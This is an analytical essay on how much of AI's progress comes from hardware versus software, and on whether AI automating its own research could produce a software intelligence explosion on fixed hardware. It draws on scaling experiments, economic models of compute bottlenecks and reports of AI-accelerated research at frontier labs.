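If physical compute grows fourfold a year, these estimates imply very different shares for software.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Software's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 43% |
| Amodei | 4-fold | 50% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 62% |
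| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2- to 50-fold | 33% to 74% |
| Catch-up estimate | 60-fold | 75% |

The evidence rules out hardware as the source of nearly all of AI's progress, at least if effective compute is a sensible measure. It is too weak to show whether hardware or software contributed more.

### Improvements that need a large computer

Epoch AI finds the high estimates odd because OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. At tenfold a year, efficiency should have improved about a millionfold between them.

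To find the source of the gains, Gundlach's team took a small Transformer, the kind of network that nearly all language models now use, and changed one component at a time, such as the way it tracks word order or the procedure that adjusts its parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a fixed level of error. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older kind of network called an LSTM, improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7-fold, so some of the improvements overlap.

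Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the researchers could explain less than a hundredfold gain in small models, far below 22,000-fold. They suspected that some improvements matter more in larger training runs, so they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes.

As training compute C increases, a model's error falls towards a minimum that no amount of training removes. The part above the minimum falls roughly as aC^(−α) for an LSTM and bC^(−β) for a Transformer, where a and b are constants and the exponents α and β say how steeply the error falls. If we set the two errors equal, the Transformer's advantage in efficiency is proportional to

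C^(β/α − 1).

The advantage is the same at every scale if the exponents are equal, and grows with compute if β is larger. With hypothetical exponents of α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, it grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times as much compute makes it ten times as large.

In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. By contrast, removing the improvements that developers had made to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed how steeply the error fell as compute increased.

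The other improvement that depended on scale was a better way to divide compute between parameters and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. A developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. The two methods give similar results for small models but different results for large ones.

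Gundlach's team extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla recipe 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of software progress gives about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain the team attributes to a decade of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips.

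### How strong is the evidence for scale dependence?

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. Epoch AI objects that applying such results to the models of 2023 means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The researchers themselves say that the exact figures are sensitive to how steeply the LSTM's error falls. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large runs, so better tuning might improve their results. Similarly, a training procedure called SGD long seemed much worse for Transformers than another called Adam, until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap.

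Ho and colleagues considered the same possibility and judged changes in the exponents to be negligible. But their evidence came from published models, whose training compute grew steadily over the years, so it is hard to separate improvements due to time from improvements due to scale. Experiments that vary compute while keeping the algorithm the same are better suited to the question, so we can trust the direction of Gundlach's result more than its exact size.

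*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequence with an extreme case. Instead of multiplying the quality of the algorithms, A, by training compute, T, it supposes that capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms make no difference. If T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. Anyone who estimated efficiency in the usual way, by dividing capability by compute, would see it rise from 10 to 100 and report a tenfold improvement in software, though nobody had changed the software.

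The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

This is less of a problem over short periods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next. If the old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra computing power, the company can run the new algorithms with 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks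 companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that scale therefore inflates their estimates only slightly. However, these numbers are hypothetical, and companies haven't published the real ones.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Gundlach's experiments leave out changes in training data, which may have contributed more to progress than any change in design since the Transformer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) cites AI companies' spending on data. The data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion. Developers also train models on text written by other models, often to improve specific skills.

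Patel and Han (2026) tested this directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of recipe and text. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections drew on much more of the internet, and some were filtered by a program trained to pick out the text that helps models most.

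With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, six years of better data improved efficiency 12-fold on ten fairly easy tests, and six years of better models improved it 3.7-fold. Data supplied about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the newer data without using the newer model.

The experiment is good evidence about small models but may not apply to large ones. A small model can't store much, so junk crowds out useful information, while a large one may have room for almost everything. Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment with small models mostly doesn't measure.

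Better data also makes efficiency harder to define. Millidge remarks that Meta's older Llama 2 probably retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does. Nobody tests for that, so the newer model counts as more efficient partly because its developers chose to train it on more useful material. Better data improves what a model learns without improving how it learns. Brooks's complaint applies here too, because much of the human ingenuity went into choosing the training data.

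Some gains from better data also depend on compute that can go uncounted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train BERT first. If we count only DistilBERT's training, a saving that depended on earlier compute looks like pure software progress.

### What falling prices show

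Prices are easier to observe than training compute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

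Part of this gain came from cheaper computing rather than better software. Roodman and Bye report that AI's price fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing rates on a logarithmic scale, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and the remaining gain of about 8.5-fold would need other explanations.

Competition also affects prices. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. A reader adds that investors cover some companies' losses, so customers may pay less than the true cost. These prices also cover only the use of models, not their training, and a company can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to use.

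*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove some of these effects. It considers only open models, which many companies compete to offer, and divides out the fall in hardware prices. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the result is an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. *The Price of Progress* cites another study in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

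Even adjusting for hardware is difficult. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity, measured in arithmetic operations, grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Someone who adjusted only for arithmetic would wrongly credit software with the remaining 1.8-fold gain, which came from better hardware.

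### The supply of chips

If many software improvements work best in large training runs, the supply of chips affects both factors in effective compute. Emberson estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

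The leading companies' compute spending is still growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But a company can outgrow the total supply only by taking a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely.

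If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and efficiency still tripled, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year and software's share would rise from 44% to 55%. But if Gundlach's team is right, efficiency would probably grow more slowly too. Slower growth in hardware could also delay the discovery of better algorithms, because an algorithm's advantage may be clear only in very large training runs.

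### Can anyone separate hardware from software?

Gundlach's figures allow a rough comparison between an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP and a 2023 Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The Transformer used 1.3 million times as much compute and used it 3,360 times as efficiently, so its effective compute was about 4.4 billion times as large.

Software's share of the total gain is 14% or 37% on a logarithmic scale, depending on whether software or hardware improved first, although the beginning and the end are the same. If the hardware had improved first, the larger computer would have supplied a 1.3 million-fold gain, and better software would then have added a 3,360-fold gain, or 37% of the total. If the software had improved first, it would have supplied only a 20-fold gain, or 14% of the total, and the larger computer would have accounted for the rest.

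These shares are probably too low because they leave out data and post-training. Adding Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data would raise them to about 22% and 43%. That calculation mixes different years and tests, but the gap between the two figures remains, because it comes from improvements that need both new software and a larger computer.

Researchers can therefore separate the effects of hardware and software for a particular change by trying the new software on the old computer, but no single percentage correctly describes software's share of progress over a whole decade. That also makes the past a poor guide to how far AI could improve on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found so many algorithms suited to huge computers because they expected to have huge computers. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, researchers would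 have had good reason to look for different algorithms.

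## Could better software alone carry AI further on fixed hardware?

Even if nobody could make another AI chip, AI companies could still improve their software. Once AI systems did the research, each improvement would also make them better at finding the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this could happen without new hardware, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

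They start from an AI that can handle the whole development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished system. A company could use the hardware that trained this AI to run far more copies of it than there are leading human researchers, so progress would speed up at once. It would then keep accelerating only if the extra research done by better AI outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements, since researchers find the easy ones first.

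### What r measures

Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If S is software efficiency and R is cumulative research effort, S is proportional to Rʳ.

Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do the work. It therefore takes

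2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 1.5, each takes about 79% as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, would take just over two years if r is 1.5, five years if r is 1, and about 511 years if r is 0.5.

When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains that people who use such models expect them to fail before that point, and claim only that progress might follow the curve for long enough to matter. Ord also points out that S measures efficiency rather than intelligence. A thousandfold gain could mean a thousand times as many researchers of the same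 ability, and it is much harder to say how clever a single AI could become.

### Estimates of r

A common estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. Eth and Davidson compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research.

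*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that r is uncertain enough that it could be below 1, and that the measures of inputs and outputs are very imperfect. For example, Epoch AI's range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If research inputs double each year, that range puts r anywhere from 1 to 5.6.

Past researchers also had more compute every year, which a count of people leaves out. Suppose the number of researchers doubles each year, their compute quadruples, and software efficiency triples. If labour and compute matter equally, research input grows by √(2 × 4), or about 2.8-fold, and r falls from 1.6 to about 1.06.

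That value of r is above 1 but would still be too low for an explosion. On fixed hardware, AI can increase only the labour, and doubling the labour multiplies research input by only √2, so r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. These growth rates are invented, but they show that the same history can imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the role we assume compute plays in research.

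### Would the researchers run out of compute?

AI researchers usually have to train models to find out which ideas work, and extra researchers are of little use if they are all waiting for chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this the best objection to an explosion and expresses it with a formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

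Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is research labour and α is the weight on compute. ρ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is zero, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

Davidson gives labour and compute equal weights, so α is 0.5. With compute fixed at its present level (K = 1) and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes

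Y = [0.5 + 0.5 L^(−0.2)]^(−5).

With today's labour (L = 1), Y is 1. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) falls to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32. Even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could therefore speed up software progress by at most a factor of 32. The same formula gives the following results for other amounts of labour and other values of ρ.

| Research labour, relative to today | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
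|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI raised the objection using an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson reports that economists' estimates for various industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace between about 2 and 100 times today's.

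The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights, although Davidson treats this as less important. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 412 if compute has a weight of 0.3 and 6 if the weight is 0.7. The figure of 32 is therefore an illustration rather than a measurement.

Software progress at 32 times today's pace would still be extraordinary, but it would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input could no longer grow to compensate.

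### What company data imply

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in AI research. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which companies increase compute per employee in response to compute becoming 1% cheaper relative to wages. It is related to Davidson's parameter ρ by σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

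As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies used so much more of it that Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58. At that value, enough labour could make up for a shortage of compute, and a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that even a fixed number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill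 and Wu find that implausible.

The second estimate deserves little confidence. The researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption implies that every company in their data could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and it is hard to estimate the effect of an input that never changes. The first estimate uses the same rough figures but depends less on that assumption. The study shows why the definition of the scarce input is so important, but it doesn't establish which definition is right.

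In his 2025 note, Davidson had already replied to the argument about near-frontier experiments. Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. He adds that researchers can often learn from small experiments, and that every gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given quality.

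This is a good reply, but its historical part has a weakness. If Gundlach's team is right, much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using them in ever larger training runs. The growth of those runs may have hidden how much having fewer large experiments slowed progress, and that growth could not continue on fixed hardware.

Davidson also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies often varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or millions. The studies also measure labour by the number of workers, but AIs doing research could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as its best people.

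Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would hardly slow an explosion in its early stages. The table casts some doubt on the second conclusion, because with a thousand times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast if ρ is 0 as if it is −0.2. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at only 10% to 40%.

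A follow-up, Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates are informed guesses, and they describe growth well short of unlimited.

### Algorithms that need bigger computers

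In November 2026, Davidson considered whether algorithms that work best in large training runs weaken the case further. He imagines that mixture-of-experts models improve efficiency 1.1-fold in small runs but fourfold in much larger ones. If developers discover the method and then enlarge their training runs a thousandfold, the method will look like a major software advance, even though it would remain a minor one on fixed hardware. Estimates of r based on past progress are therefore too high.

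He thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. In his invented example, correcting a year's efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers r by about a quarter.

Reducing r by a quarter would lower the top of Ho and Whitfill's range from 1.9 to about 1.4, which still allows an explosion, and the bottom from 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Researchers who can run only small experiments might also overlook algorithms whose benefits appear at larger scales. That would slow the discovery of new methods, and correcting the past estimates doesn't account for this slowdown.

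### Training takes time

Even with enough chips, a company has to wait for each new model to finish training. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time between generations of AI shrinks towards zero. A fixed training time therefore rules out infinite growth, but progress could still be explosive. If each generation took three months and made AI ten times more efficient, efficiency would grow 10,000-fold in a year.

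Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms can also shorten training. They can, but a company has to choose how to use each gain. If efficiency doubles, the company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time. The more of each gain it uses to shorten training, the less each generation of models improves.

### The sceptics

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that any of these feedback loops would last. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch are soon gone. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving from 1971 to 2014, but only because growing research budgets made up for an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research.

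Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, however, because r already accounts for them. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only about four times to keep up the pace, so r was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite falling productivity. Drug research looks much less favourable, and software could resemble either chips or drugs.

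Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the process becomes only ten times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several possible bottlenecks in AI research, including tasks that only people can do, compute for experiments, compute for training, and data.

More copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can do, but a more capable AI might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore models the two kinds of improvement separately. In the simple example above, if the part that AI can't speed up fell from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. The paper doesn't model compute bottlenecks, so it can't show whether AI that could do every research task would have enough chips to do them.

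The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) draws his doubts from recent AI data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources to maintain their pace, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. The objection is serious because a company can get a lot of help from AI and still need more chips every year. But Naam also argued in September 2026 that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and evidence of at least some acceleration appeared within weeks.

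### Choosing better experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs less compute to reach the same result. Suppose a developer wants to find the highest learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) at which a model still trains without breaking down. The answer is one of 1,024 settings, ordered from lowest to highest. Testing them one by one could take about 1,000 training runs. Testing the middle remaining setting and ruling out half of the rest each time takes only 10, so the better strategy has the same effect as about a hundred times as much hardware.

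But it can't replace the hardware entirely. A test with two possible results can at best halve the number of remaining answers, so no strategy can guarantee success in fewer than 10 runs (log₂ 1,024). Those runs also have to happen one after another, while a company with enough chips could test every setting at once and finish sooner.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming, which separated skill at choosing experiments from skill at writing code. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

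The best experts needed about 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores, with an uncertainty range from 1.15 to 4.37. For experiments of this kind, switching from the best expert to the model was therefore worth about as much as having 2.3 times as many chips. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

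The models' final scores, however, showed no such acceleration. They had doubled at a steady rate since 2023, about every 14.6 months. Reaching a known score with less compute is evidently different from reaching a much better score.

The experiments were also small. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one H100 chip, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at full speed. Training Grok 4 took roughly 3.5 million times as much computation. The models may be equally good at planning large experiments, but Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test that. They also gave the models the problems to solve, so the results don't show whether AI can choose worthwhile problems.

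### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Companies' own reports differ. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one unusually good model to more compute and better organisation.

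The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different emphasis, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, though a recent change might not show up in the trend.

Automating programming may not speed up research much. If programming takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, the other 60% of the work remains, so research becomes only about 1.7 times as fast.

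Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the main estimate as about 1.9 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

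That estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the method, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of what the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, at a target value of $1.4 trillion. The timing is a good reason to want more of the evidence in public, but it doesn't show that METR was wrong, and the team had access to far more data than any outside critic.

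If the doubling is real, AI must have made research labour much more productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If hardware and software used to contribute equally to progress, and hardware still improves at the same rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and compute are equally important and ρ is zero, tripling software progress with the same experimental compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and Anthropic's staff informally reported gains of about twelvefold.

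We can't tell from this calculation whether compute will become a bottleneck later. If ρ is −0.2 instead of zero, tripling software progress takes about 12 times as much labour instead of 9. Informal reports are no help in distinguishing these two figures, even though a ρ of zero allows unlimited acceleration and a ρ of −0.2 limits it to 32 times the earlier pace. The evidence does count against the lowest ceilings, because a tripling of software progress would rule out a maximum of twice the earlier pace.

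Anthropic was also buying more chips throughout the period, so its progress does not show what software alone can do. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

### The data that would settle it

Most of the necessary data is inside AI companies, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out. Companies could publish how much compute they use each year for experiments, separately from training, and how many people and AI agents work on research. These figures would replace the weakest assumption in Whitfill and Wu's study. Davidson asks companies to report how well new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute, which would show how much software improves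 while hardware stays fixed.

A controlled experiment would be more informative still. A company could give several teams of AI agents the same research problems and the same number of chips for experiments, but vary the number of agents widely. With a thousand times as many agents, the pace would rise about 32-fold if ρ is zero, tenfold if it is −0.2, and fivefold if it is −0.4. With only ten times as many, the pace would rise between 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold across the values of ρ in the table, a range too narrow to tell them apart with noisy data. The company would also have to repeat the experiment with larger training runs, since a strategy that saves compute on small models may not work on large ones.
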